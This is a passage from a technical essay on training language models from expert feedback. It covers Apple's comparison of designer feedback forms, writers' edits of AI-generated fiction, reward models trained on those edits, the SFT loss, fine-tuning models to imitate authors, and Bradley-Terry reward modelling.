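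If the editor repairs only the worst sentence, the revision may still be far from good, and a model that imitates it will learn to write mediocre endings. The revision can still be used in a preference pair, because it is better than the original. Editors also differ greatly in how much they change. When three of the writers in Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's study edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 changes per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. Across the whole study, the amount of editing correlated only weakly with a paragraph's mark (−0.31).

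### Apple's comparison of four forms

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) directly compared several forms of feedback in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*. They recruited 21 designers at Apple, whose experience ranged from two to more than thirty years. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order, and received a meal voucher.

The designers judged web pages generated by Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model that writes code. It produced 32 pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, an existing model that scores interface designs, then selected the eight highest-scoring pages from each set so that the designers would not spend time on obvious failures.

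In the ranking task, designers chose between two pages made from the same description. In the commenting task, they typed a list of criticisms of one page. In the sketching task, they drew boxes or points on the page and attached a note to each. In the revising task, they fixed the page themselves in a design program. They produced 1,460 annotations, each consisting of all the feedback a designer gave on one page or pair of pages.

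| | Ranking | Commenting | Sketching | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 1,063 | 152 | 181 | 64 |
| Average time for each | 12.5 seconds | about 1.5 minutes | about 1.2 minutes | 3.45 minutes |
| Researchers agreed with the pair | 49.2% | 57.3% | 63.6% | 76.1% |
| Model trained on the pairs | no gain or slight loss | no gain or slight loss | largest gain | gain |

Designers made 4.8 rankings a minute, so ranking produced more than 15 times as many annotations as revising. Sketching was quicker than commenting, probably because a designer who has drawn a box around a button doesn't need to describe where it is. Notes in the sketching task averaged 42 characters, against 87 for comments, but they were more concrete and designers left more of them per page. A typical sketch note was a request for larger text, whereas a typical comment was a complaint about poor information hierarchy.

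The researchers turned all the feedback into preference pairs. A ranking was already a pair, and they paired each revision with the original. For comments, they gave Qwen2.5-Coder the page's code and the list of criticisms, asked it to make the improvements, and labelled the new page as the better one. They did the same with sketches, but matched each note to the code that drew the boxed region. The preferred page in the comment and sketch pairs was therefore a model's attempt to follow the designer's advice, and no designer confirmed that it had worked.

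Six members of the research team then compared pairs of pages from all four tasks without knowing which page the designer's feedback favoured. They made 695 choices, and the table shows how often they picked the favoured page. When the feedback was a ranking, they picked it no more often than they would have by chance.

Next, the researchers trained a separate reward model on each form of feedback. Training penalised a reward model whenever it didn't score the preferred page higher than the other by a small fixed margin. They used each reward model to tune a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, and compared the four results with the untuned model and with a copy tuned on UIClip's scores alone. The same six people made 405 blind comparisons. They liked the sketch-trained model best. The revision-trained model and the one tuned on UIClip alone also improved on the untuned model, but the models trained on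 rankings and comments were no better than the untuned model, or slightly worse.

Finally, Wu and colleagues used the sketch reward model to tune two other models, and both improved. The judges preferred pages from the tuned Qwen3-Coder to pages from GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model. This is a striking result for 181 annotated pages, although Qwen3-Coder already beat the best model from the first comparison before it was tuned.

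### Problems with the comparison

The six researchers, not the designers, judged the finished models, and the researchers' own choices had already been used to measure the quality of the data from each form of feedback. Feedback that matched their taste would naturally produce models they liked, so the results on data quality and on the finished models support each other less than they seem to. In Coyne's terms, treating agreement with the team as quality makes the designers extensions of the team. Hiding the models' names prevented open favouritism, but the researchers' taste could still affect their judgements. A panel of outside designers would have been a better test.

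The four agreement figures also come from different kinds of pairs. In a revision pair, a professional has tried to fix one page's faults, and the two pages otherwise look much alike. In a ranking pair, both pages have passed the UIClip filter, and they may differ in many ways without either being clearly better. Wu and colleagues expected the filter to lower agreement on rankings. The 76.1% agreement on revisions may therefore mean that people can spot a repair, rather than that designers judge better while revising. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have shown the revision pairs to other designers in the ranking task. If those designers had picked the revised page about 76% of the time, the kind of pair would explain the figure.

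The two groups were answering slightly different questions. When both pages were poor, designers in the ranking task were instructed to choose the better starting point for a fix, while the researchers chose the better design. A page with a sound layout and ugly colours might be the better starting point but the worse design.

Other studies suggest that designers' rankings are noisy but not random. *DesignPref* (2025) gathered 12,000 comparisons of interface designs from 20 professional designers and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25. Like kappa, alpha is zero when people agree only by chance, but it can handle many raters. In *TASTE*, Zhu and colleagues found that agreement on all nine criteria was higher than random rankings would produce. They compared pages from four models without filtering for quality, which probably made the differences easier to see. Apple's 49.2% therefore seems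 to reflect its particular pairs and judges more than ranking in general.

Synthetic labels also complicate the training results. The designers had seen only the best eight of every 32 pages, so the researchers added pairs drawn from all 32 and used UIClip to pick the winners. Each draw in training had a 50% chance of using one of these synthetic pairs. The designers' contribution should therefore be measured against the model tuned on UIClip alone, not the untuned model. The researchers also trained every reward model for only 100 steps, with 32 pairs in each. If half of those pairs came from designers, the training went through the revisions about 25 times and the sketches about nine times, but through the rankings only one and a half times, so it made little use of the rankings' main advantage, which was how many there were.

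### Many quick answers or a few careful ones

Because each task had the same amount of designers' time, Apple's study comes close to asking what an hour of an expert's attention buys. A rough calculation helps here. Suppose each label is right with probability $p$ and the mistakes are random. When the signal is weak, $n$ such labels are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(2p-1)^2$$

labels with no mistakes. If $p$ is 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, and any number of them is worth nothing.

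If we use the researchers' agreement as a stand-in for $p$, the 64 revisions are worth about 17 perfect labels, the 181 sketches about 13, the 152 comments three, and the 1,063 rankings less than one. These estimates fit the broad result that revisions and sketches helped, while comments and rankings did not, but they don't explain why sketches beat revisions. Wu and colleagues attribute that to the sketch dataset being almost three times as large. However, each model took part in only about 135 comparisons, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

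The result depends heavily on the 49.2% figure for rankings, which is close to a coin toss. If designers' rankings had been as reliable as the 62.4% agreement in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, the 1,063 rankings would have been worth about 65 perfect labels, nearly four times as much as the revisions. Even 56.4% would have been enough to match the revisions. That is just within the margin of error on 49.2%, which is roughly seven and a half points either way with about 170 choices for each form of feedback.

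Apple's study shows that a few careful revisions can beat many quick rankings when the pairs are hard to tell apart, but not that they generally do. A developer can check whether its own pairs are hard to tell apart by having two experts rank the same hundred and comparing their answers before commissioning ten thousand more rankings.

### What writers change in AI prose

The largest body of evidence on revision in creative work comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing. The writers edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours, so each paragraph cost about $4 and took about seven minutes. The *TASTE* designers earned about $90 an hour and spent around 24 seconds on each comparison,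 or roughly 60 cents' worth of time.

In a pilot, eight writers had marked faults and named them in their own words. They used about 50 names, which the researchers merged into seven categories. In the full study, the writers made 8,035 edits and assigned each to a category:

- awkward word choice and phrasing, 28%
- poor sentence structure, 20%
- unnecessary or redundant exposition, 18%
- clichés, 17%
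- purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense, which made up the rest

About three-quarters of the edits replaced a passage, 18% deleted something, and only 8% inserted something, with similar proportions for all three models. In ending A of the boat story, the woman's explanation that she has forgiven her father would count as unnecessary exposition.

The writers agreed more about where the prose went wrong than about what was wrong with it. In one paragraph, numbers were "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two writers called this a cliché. One of them toned it down so that the numbers merely stared back, and the other replaced it with an image of numbers racing one another to a great height. A third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Across the 50 paragraphs that three writers edited, the passages they marked had an overlap of 0.57 on a scale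 from 0 to 1. When the researchers also required the same category, the figure fell to 0.23. A stricter test was bound to lower the figure, but the size of the drop suggests that the writers agreed somewhat more than their choice of categories shows. Hume thought critics agreed about general terms and disagreed about particular works, which is nearly the opposite of what these writers did.

To check whether the edits had improved the paragraphs, 12 of the writers ranked each original against another writer's edit and a model's edit. They put the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. The model's edits had the same average rank, 1.99 out of three, whether a writer had marked the faults for the model or the model had found them itself. The model apparently lacked the skill to write something better, rather than knowledge of where the faults were, which might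 also explain why comments did so little in Apple's study.

Chakrabarty and colleagues use these results to argue against forced choices between two flawed outputs, which they say don't improve alignment. That goes a bit far, because a writer who prefers a cliché to a muddled sentence reveals something about her priorities. But if nearly every output contains clichés, rankings will seldom give the model a paragraph without them, whereas a revision can.

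### A reward model trained on the edits

In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) enlarged the dataset to 1,282 paragraphs and used about 1,000 of them to train reward models on the edits. They treated the edited version as the better of each pair and also used the writers' scores from before and after editing.

They tested the result on five sets of judgements about writing, 4,729 in total. Their best reward model picked the preferred text 74.3% of the time, averaged over the five sets, compared with 60.5% for a leading general-purpose reward model.

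However, the average overstates the new model's performance. The model scored 99.8% on the one set of the five that compares human writing with AI writing. A commercial AI-text detector, which was built to identify who wrote a text and not to judge its quality, scored 100% on the same set. Without that set, the model's average falls to 67.9%. Every pair in the training data has one text written entirely by a machine and one that a person has worked on, so a reward model can do well on these pairs by learning to recognise signs of human writing. Any dataset of experts' revisions to model outputs carries the same risk.

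A test set in which people wrote both texts gives better evidence of taste. It pairs passages by award-winning authors with imitations by creative writing students, and the reward model picked the preferred passage 67.3% of the time. On votes from the general public, the same model scored only 51.0%, against 55.8% for the general-purpose reward model. The public may want something different from writing than trained writers do, or its votes may just be noisy. Either way, a developer that trains on writers' edits should not expect every reader to like the results.

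Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the reward model to choose between edits. They trained models to edit their own drafts, produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and had the reward model pick one. Nine professional writers then ranked its pick against a randomly chosen edit and the first draft. Its pick had an average rank of 1.58, ahead of 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the scores were more than a point apart. When the gap was half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time.

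### When experts write comments

At a larger scale, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had more than 7,000 people write comments on chatbot answers and revise them. The dataset contains comments on 81,642 answers and revised versions of 14,461. One group wrote the comments and another group made the edits, which exposed a problem that is easy to miss when one person does both. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they personally disliked. Those edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them slightly. The researchers suspected that editors were cutting because deleting is easier than writing. (In fiction a cut may be exactly right, as it is for ending A, so length alone won't reveal a lazy editor.)

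Another problem with revisions was that a model trained to reproduce the edited answers often copied the original. Most of an edited answer is unchanged, so a model can get most of the words right by copying, without learning what the editor changed. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it further on pairs that ranked a good edit above an unchanged copy.

Comments look more valuable when a reward model learns from them directly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert and wrote a detailed critique of each story, followed by a score out of 100. One reward model learned to produce similar critiques and scores, while another learned from the scores alone, using the same number of stories. Within 200 steps, further training against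 the scores-only model made the stories worse by the expert's standard. The reward model trained on critiques did much better, and with regular updates it produced as much improvement as training on the expert's scores directly. In a smaller run, critiques alone worked as well as critiques with scores.

This is promising, but the expert was a model that wrote its critique first and then scored the story with the critique in view, so the two were bound to agree. A human editor may feel that an ending is wrong and look for a reason afterwards. Like the people in Polanyi's example who reacted to one syllable and named another, she may give a reason other than the one that moved her. Ye and Benton's experiment doesn't show how well a reward model would learn from critiques written after the judgement.

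### Which form suits which task

Scores help a developer judge individual outputs, such as whether a story is good enough to use as a demonstration. They also help the developer weigh improvements on different prompts against each other. All the raters should score some of the same outputs, so that the developer can tell whether a rater's low scores come from harsh marking or from being given weaker outputs.

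Ranking works best when the model already produces some good outputs and experts can tell which are better. It also suits experts who can recognise quality but can't quickly produce it. An editor may see immediately which of two poems is better without knowing how to improve the other. If the outputs differ in several ways, a separate ranking for each is worthwhile.

Comments are useful for faults that an expert can describe but doesn't have time to fix, such as a plot that depends on a coincidence. If the fault is in a specific passage, she should mark that passage too. If a model will revise the text based on her comments, she should check the revision before the developer adds it to the data as an improvement.

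Revision works best on drafts that are already fairly good. Wang and colleagues left out answers that most raters found perfect, since there was nothing to fix, and answers that most found useless, since an editor would have to start again. For the useless ones, it makes more sense to ask the expert for a demonstration.

A developer can also combine ranking and revision to make better use of the editor's time. The editor could quickly rank pairs of endings, with the option of saying that she likes neither, and revise only the better ending of each pair she rejects. The rankings would then cover the cases where the model can already write an ending she would accept, and her revisions would cover the rest.

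## Training on expert examples

When a developer uses one of the fiction editor's endings for SFT, an algorithm works through it one token at a time. At each point, it gives the model the prompt and everything the editor had written so far, checks the probability the model assigns to the token she wrote next, and adjusts the model to make that token more likely.

### Every word is a target

The algorithm tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative log probability of the editor's tokens, added up over the whole text:

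$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A token the model was certain of adds nothing to the loss. A token it gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The sum normally covers only the response, as in *Aegis* (2025), so the model learns to write endings rather than requests for them.

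The formula does not include the editor's reasons for choosing a word. She may have spent ten minutes on the last line and typed the one before it without thinking, but the words of both lines are targets. The model can learn her preference for plain verbs even if she is unaware of it, and it can learn a bad habit, such as starting too many sentences with "And", in the same way.

Suppose that at 100 similar points in their stories, a group of experts wrote the plain verb "went" 80 times and "trudged" 20 times. Before training, the model gives "went" 10% and "trudged" 90%. Its average loss at these points is

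$$-(0.8 \ln 0.10 + 0.2 \ln 0.90) = 1.86 \text{ nats}$$

The loss falls as the model gives "went" more probability, and reaches its minimum of 0.50 nats at 80%, the same share as the experts. At 99% the loss is back up to 0.93, because the model gives "trudged" so little probability that each occurrence adds a large loss. So the model learns how often experts use the plain verb in such places, not that the plain verb is better.

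The remaining 0.50 nats is the loss from expert choices that the model can't predict from the context. If all 20 uses of "trudged" came from comic narrators, the model could reduce the loss further by learning to recognise comic narrators, even if no expert had ever noticed the pattern. SFT can pick up an unstated standard in this way. But if the 20 came from one editor in five who dislikes plain verbs, and the text before the verb doesn't reveal which editor is writing, the model can do no better than follow her taste at random a fifth of the time. Its stories will then read as if several people had taken turns writing them.

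The loss also doesn't depend on how much a word matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave this as a reason for going beyond SFT, since making up a fact and picking a different synonym count as the same kind of error. Ending B depends on the word "never" in the woman's answer to the buyer. A model that gives "never" a 50% probability has the same loss on that word as on "tells" when it gives "tells" and "says" 50% each, but only getting "never" wrong would ruin the story.

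Training on expert examples gives weak demonstrations as much weight as strong ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that it pushes the model to give some probability to every response in the data, including the poorer ones. Training can do harm if the data is worse on the whole than what the model already writes. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024), a paper on machine translation, describes this as teaching the model to reproduce errors. As models improve, fewer people can write demonstrations worth imitating.

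### Fifty authors and their imitators

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, tested how much a model can learn from very good prose by comparing 28 trained writers with three language models. Twenty-seven of the writers had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing at an American university, and the other was a doctoral student or graduate in English.

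The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Han Kang, with the help of five doctoral students in English. For each author, they summarised the content of a published passage. The writers received this summary, 20 excerpts from the author's books and a description of the author's style, then wrote the passage in that style, in 200 to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 a passage with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and each wrote one passage per author.

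The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the authors' complete works as ebooks and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. Novels don't come with the prompts that SFT needs, so the researchers had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, who was in it and whether the narration was in the first or third person. Each training prompt asked for a passage of a given length about that content in the author's style, and the response was the author's own passage. This technique is called instruction back-translation. The researchers kept each author's test passage out of the training data.

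The 28 writers then served as expert judges, alongside 131 college-educated lay judges from the United States and Britain. They read one human and one AI passage about the same content, without being told which was which, and chose the better written. In a separate task, they saw the original and chose the passage closer to its style. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority choice was used. No writer judged her own work.

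| Pairs in which the majority chose the AI passage | Prompted models (150 pairs) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay judges, on quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, on style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges, on style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI passage came from a prompted model. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs. The lay judges' quality preferences changed much less because they had leaned towards the AI passages from the start.

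The prompted models had 20 carefully chosen excerpts and a description of each author's style written by people who study literature. The fine-tuned models did far better with only the author's name, a summary and many examples, which makes the result relevant to tacit judgement. It does not establish that the examples conveyed what the description could not, because fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting on average, and no model received both the description and the complete works.

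### What the judges said they were looking for

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences and point to the text. Lay judges mostly wrote that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful but seldom described what made them so. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them.

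The experts wrote more, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, particular images and sentence rhythm, and they marked passages down for overwriting or for a voice that seemed affected. They also tended to notice the same things. In one pair of passages imitating Annie Ernaux, a working-class narrator watches a girl eat yogurt in a smart restaurant. Two experts preferred the version in which the narrator simply remarks that she didn't know what yogurt was. Both objected that the other version explained too much, as the editor does about ending A.

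The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay judges did. Their kappas ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 on quality and from 0.54 to 0.58 on style, while the lay judges' ranged from 0.07 to 0.22. Trained writers evidently share a standard that these readers lack, perhaps because they perceive more or because American writing programmes teach similar tastes. One of the writers remarked that such programmes push people to write in a very specific way.

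The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them pairs in which they had chosen the AI passage or another judge had chosen it over theirs. One writer said she might have "gone for the easier as opposed to the more unique" passage. She had apparently judged by readability while believing she valued originality. If so, a model trained on her choices would differ from one trained on her stated standard. But she said this after learning that a machine had written the passage she liked, which gave her a reason to look for a fault in her judgement.

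### One experiment, two papers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) should count as a report of the same experiment, not a replication, because the two papers share the same 28 writers, 50 authors, 150 and 90 pairs, and ethics approval number. The 2025 paper has a larger lay group, with 516 readers, and analyses individual judgements instead of majority votes.

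Majority votes exaggerate a lead, so the lead is smaller when votes are counted individually. Experts chose the fine-tuned passage on quality 58% of the time (margin of error about 52% to 63%), and lay readers chose it 70% of the time. In the smaller sample, experts and lay judges did not differ significantly after fine-tuning, but with 516 readers the lay preference for AI was clearly stronger.

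The margin of error accounts for each reader having judged several pairs, but it doesn't seem to account for the small number of AI texts. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers compared with three human versions, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI passages and an unusually good one counts three times. However, the experts' agreement on quality was highest for these pairs (0.67, against 0.41 for the prompted models). They largely agreed about which of the 30 passages were good, even though their overall preference was modest.

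The researchers also generated a new passage if the model left out part of the content or copied the original. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar, "awkward construction" and inconsistency in the fine-tuned passages. Awkward phrasing was the most common fault that professional writers corrected in AI prose in the editing study described earlier, so some of the experts' approval may be due to the copy-editing.

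### How far the result reaches

The two columns of the table aren't directly comparable, because the first covers 50 authors and three models and the second covers 30 authors and one model. The change of model doesn't explain the difference between the columns, since experts chose prompted GPT-4o's passages only 12% of the time. The change of authors probably doesn't either. When Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning for the same 30 authors, the share of quality judgements favouring the AI rose with fine-tuning for 24 of them, and the median change across all 30 was a rise of 13 percentage points. However, most of those judgements came from lay readers, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the experts' view changed for any one author.

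The human writers were at a disadvantage. They had to imitate other authors, whereas creative writing programmes mainly teach students to find a voice of their own. They worked from 20 excerpts and whatever they had read before, while the fine-tuned models had trained on everything by the author that the researchers could buy. Another weakness is that the same people wrote and judged, so they may have compared the passages with how they would have done the exercise themselves. Editors who had not taken part in the writing would have made a better panel. The models date from 2024, and current ones may need less training to write this well.

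The passages were also short. A few hundred words are enough to judge how well a writer handles sentences, but not whether she can build a plot or develop a character over a whole book.

A more basic limit comes from how the researchers built the training pairs. Suppose they had cut up a collection containing the boat story. The description of its last passage would have included the buyer asking whether the boat leaks and the woman telling him it never did. The decision to end there, without any reflection on her father, would have been in the prompt, which the loss doesn't cover. The model would have learned how to word the ending once it was told what happens, but deciding what happens was most of what made ending B good. The test also supplied the content of a published author's passage in advance, so it doesn't show that the models had learned to make that kind of decision.

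It is also unclear whether fine-tuning gave GPT-4o the authors' judgement or mainly removed its own habits. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts tended to reject those the detector rated as machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. Among the fine-tuned passages, the effect of clichés was close to zero. GPT-4o usually writes in a polite, safe manner, but it became ribald after training on the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have fine-tuned another copy on competent, undistinguished fiction. If experts had liked its passages nearly as well, most of the gain would have come from removing GPT-4o's habits.

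### How few examples are enough

Authors with many books were no easier to imitate than authors with few. The model imitating Haruki Murakami was trained on 22 books and the one imitating Tulathimutte on two, but across the 30 authors, the amount of text was unrelated to readers' preferences. Two books of ordinary length would make only about 200 to 350 passages.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

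The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 1,000 examples. Most came from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, including 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing group. The researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style, and they discarded forum answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. The examples therefore reflected a good deal of the researchers' own taste.

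Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF 65% of the time. In tests on a smaller model, training on 16 times as much data of the same sort did not improve results, but better answers and more varied prompts did. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

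Zhou and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out text written by people, even though ChatGPT rated its answers more highly. The loss therefore seemed a poor guide to answer quality, so the researchers chose when to stop training by examining the model's answers to 50 prompts. Developers who train models on fiction will probably also need an editor to read the models' stories to decide when to stop.

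Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came from chatbot answers, where style counts for a lot. They trained models on up to 10,000 examples of tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and programming. Errors of format nearly disappeared after about 100 examples. Errors of reasoning kept falling as the number grew, and accuracy roughly followed a power law:

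$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant that depends on the task and model. Under such a law each doubling of the data multiplies performance by the same factor, so there is no point at which the examples suddenly become sufficient. (It can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%.)

They then compared two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, one trained on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples and the other on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the *LIMA*-trained model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-trained model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using the same instructions as in *LIMA*, it chose the *LIMA*-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. GPT-4o preferred the answers that read well, even though far more of them were wrong. This weakens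 win rates as evidence that a few examples are enough, including some of the win rates in *LIMA*, though the human judges in that study had reached results similar to the model judge's.

Part of the dispute is about words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given level on a task:

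$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the level to reach, $\theta$ the model and $P$ a program that can use the model. The program's length includes any training examples it contains, in compressed form, so a set of examples can be compared with a clever prompt. No one can compute the true minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound on it.

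For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. The best performance the researchers could reach usually took megabytes or even gigabytes. Both sides were therefore partly right. After the model's developers had trained it further, far shorter programs reached the same level, so that training had done more than adjust the format.

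This doesn't settle the question for fiction, because the definition depends on a score and a developer would have to decide whose judgement to use. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts and lay judges would have scored the prompted models quite differently.

Recent work has focused less on the number of examples. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the quality and structure of the data matter more than the amount, and that adding data sometimes hurts. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed amount of training, repeating a small set of long worked solutions many times worked better than going through a larger set once. It is still unclear why this works. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models to find themes in qualitative data, a task closer to matters of taste, and achieved most of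 the gain with about 300 examples.

A developer could reasonably start with a few hundred excellent demonstrations and pay for more only if expert readers can see a difference in the model's writing. Varied examples, such as endings for comic stories and for stories with talkative narrators, would be a better use of the money than another hundred quiet endings about a father's death.

### Skills and faults that good examples do not convey

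The mathematics result suggests how SFT on fiction might go wrong without anyone noticing. A model trained on a hundred of the editor's endings could learn to end every story briefly, on a line of dialogue and with no reflection. Writing ending B, however, requires noticing that the father spent every trip bailing out the boat, seeing that the woman's answer is therefore a lie, and trusting the reader to understand why she tells it. If the model can't already do something like this, a hundred endings are unlikely to teach it. A mathematics test would expose the failure, but a hurried judge of fiction might accept an ending that only imitates the editor's style.

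More examples may help, as they did in mathematics, and so may a later stage of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model learned the form of an answer from very few examples, and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. That stage relied on answers that a program could check, so for stories the developer needs another source of reward.

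Good examples also give the model very little information about faults. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as reinforcement learning with the negative examples removed. When training raises the probability of "went", the total probability of all the alternatives falls. But if the experts used neither "walked" nor "perambulated", the demonstrations don't show the model that "walked" would have been fine and "perambulated" ridiculous. With enough text, the model would learn that good writers rarely use "perambulated", but a few hundred passages will not contain enough such evidence, particularly about faults larger than a word.

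Experts' examples are least likely to cover the model's worst habits. Suppose the model tends to write that silence hung in the air like a held breath. An expert editor would never write this, so her demonstrations never show how to continue after it. Once the model has written the phrase, it is continuing a text unlike any in her demonstrations, and it may follow one cliché with another.

Some methods train on mistakes directly. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds a second loss for wrong solutions, which for each token in them is

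$$-\log(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If $p$ is 0.9 this comes to 2.3, and if $p$ is 0.1 it is only 0.1, so training pushes hardest against the tokens the model was most sure of. The method also selects the wrong solutions that the model found most likely in the first place. But it lowers the probability of every token in a wrong solution, including the sensible ones, and it needs a reliable way to tell that a solution is wrong.

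An editor can give more precise information by marking the faulty passage. In the translation study *Learning from others' mistakes*, experts marked where each error was, so the model could still learn from the sound parts of a flawed text. The researchers found that ignoring everything after an error often helped, because those words continued something the model should not have written. If ending A ran on for another paragraph after the woman's reflection, training would use the sentences before the reflection as targets, make the reflection itself less likely, and skip the rest. The editor would have to identify where the story went wrong, but she would not have to write her own ending.

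## Training a reward model on expert comparisons

When an editor picks ending B over ending A, the developer gets an example of what she rejected, which endings she writes herself can't provide. To use her choices, the developer has to turn them into scores with a reward model. Most reward models start as language models. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, then trains the resulting model on preference pairs.

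### From a choice to a score

The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater will prefer one output to another:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,B) - r(x,A))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two endings have equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. The loss is again a negative log probability, this time of the rater's actual choice:

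$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose an untrained reward model scores ending A at 1.2 and ending B at 0.7. This 0.5-point gap means a predicted 38% chance that the editor will choose B. She chose B, so the loss is 0.97. The algorithm calculates how each of the model's parameters affected the two scores, then adjusts them all slightly to raise B's score relative to A's. If the gap shrinks to 0.4, the loss on this pair falls to 0.91.

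The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to her choice, or 0.62 here. If the model had given her choice a probability of 95%, the push would have been only 0.05. Training therefore concentrates on choices to which the model gave a low probability, including those that were unlikely because the editor made a mistake.

A reward model's predictions about which response an expert will prefer depend only on the difference between the responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave those predictions unchanged, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy inferred from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

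### How an unstated standard gets a weight

In a hypothetical example, editors compare 100 pairs of story endings. The endings in each pair are alike except that only one is explained. The editors choose the unexplained ending 70 times, though nobody has told them to and none of them has mentioned this preference.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the unexplained ending. Each of the 70 choices pushes its score up with a strength of $1-p$, and each of the other 30 pushes it down with a strength of $p$. The pushes balance when $70(1-p) = 30p$, which makes $p$ equal to 0.7. The lead that produces this probability is

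$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.85$$

Leaving the ending unexplained now adds 0.85 points to the score. This number describes a pattern in the model's scores. A developer couldn't look it up, because a real reward model has no single internal number for restraint.

The weight depends on how consistently editors choose a feature, not how much they care about it. If they reject endings with a spelling mistake 99% of the time, correct spelling gets a weight of 4.6 points, more than five times that of restraint. An editor would think that absurd, since she can fix a spelling mistake in a second.

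### When two explanations fit equally well

In the example, the endings differed in only one way. If the unexplained ending is also the shorter one in every pair, the data determine only the sum of the weights on restraint and brevity, which is 0.85. The table shows three ways to divide that sum.

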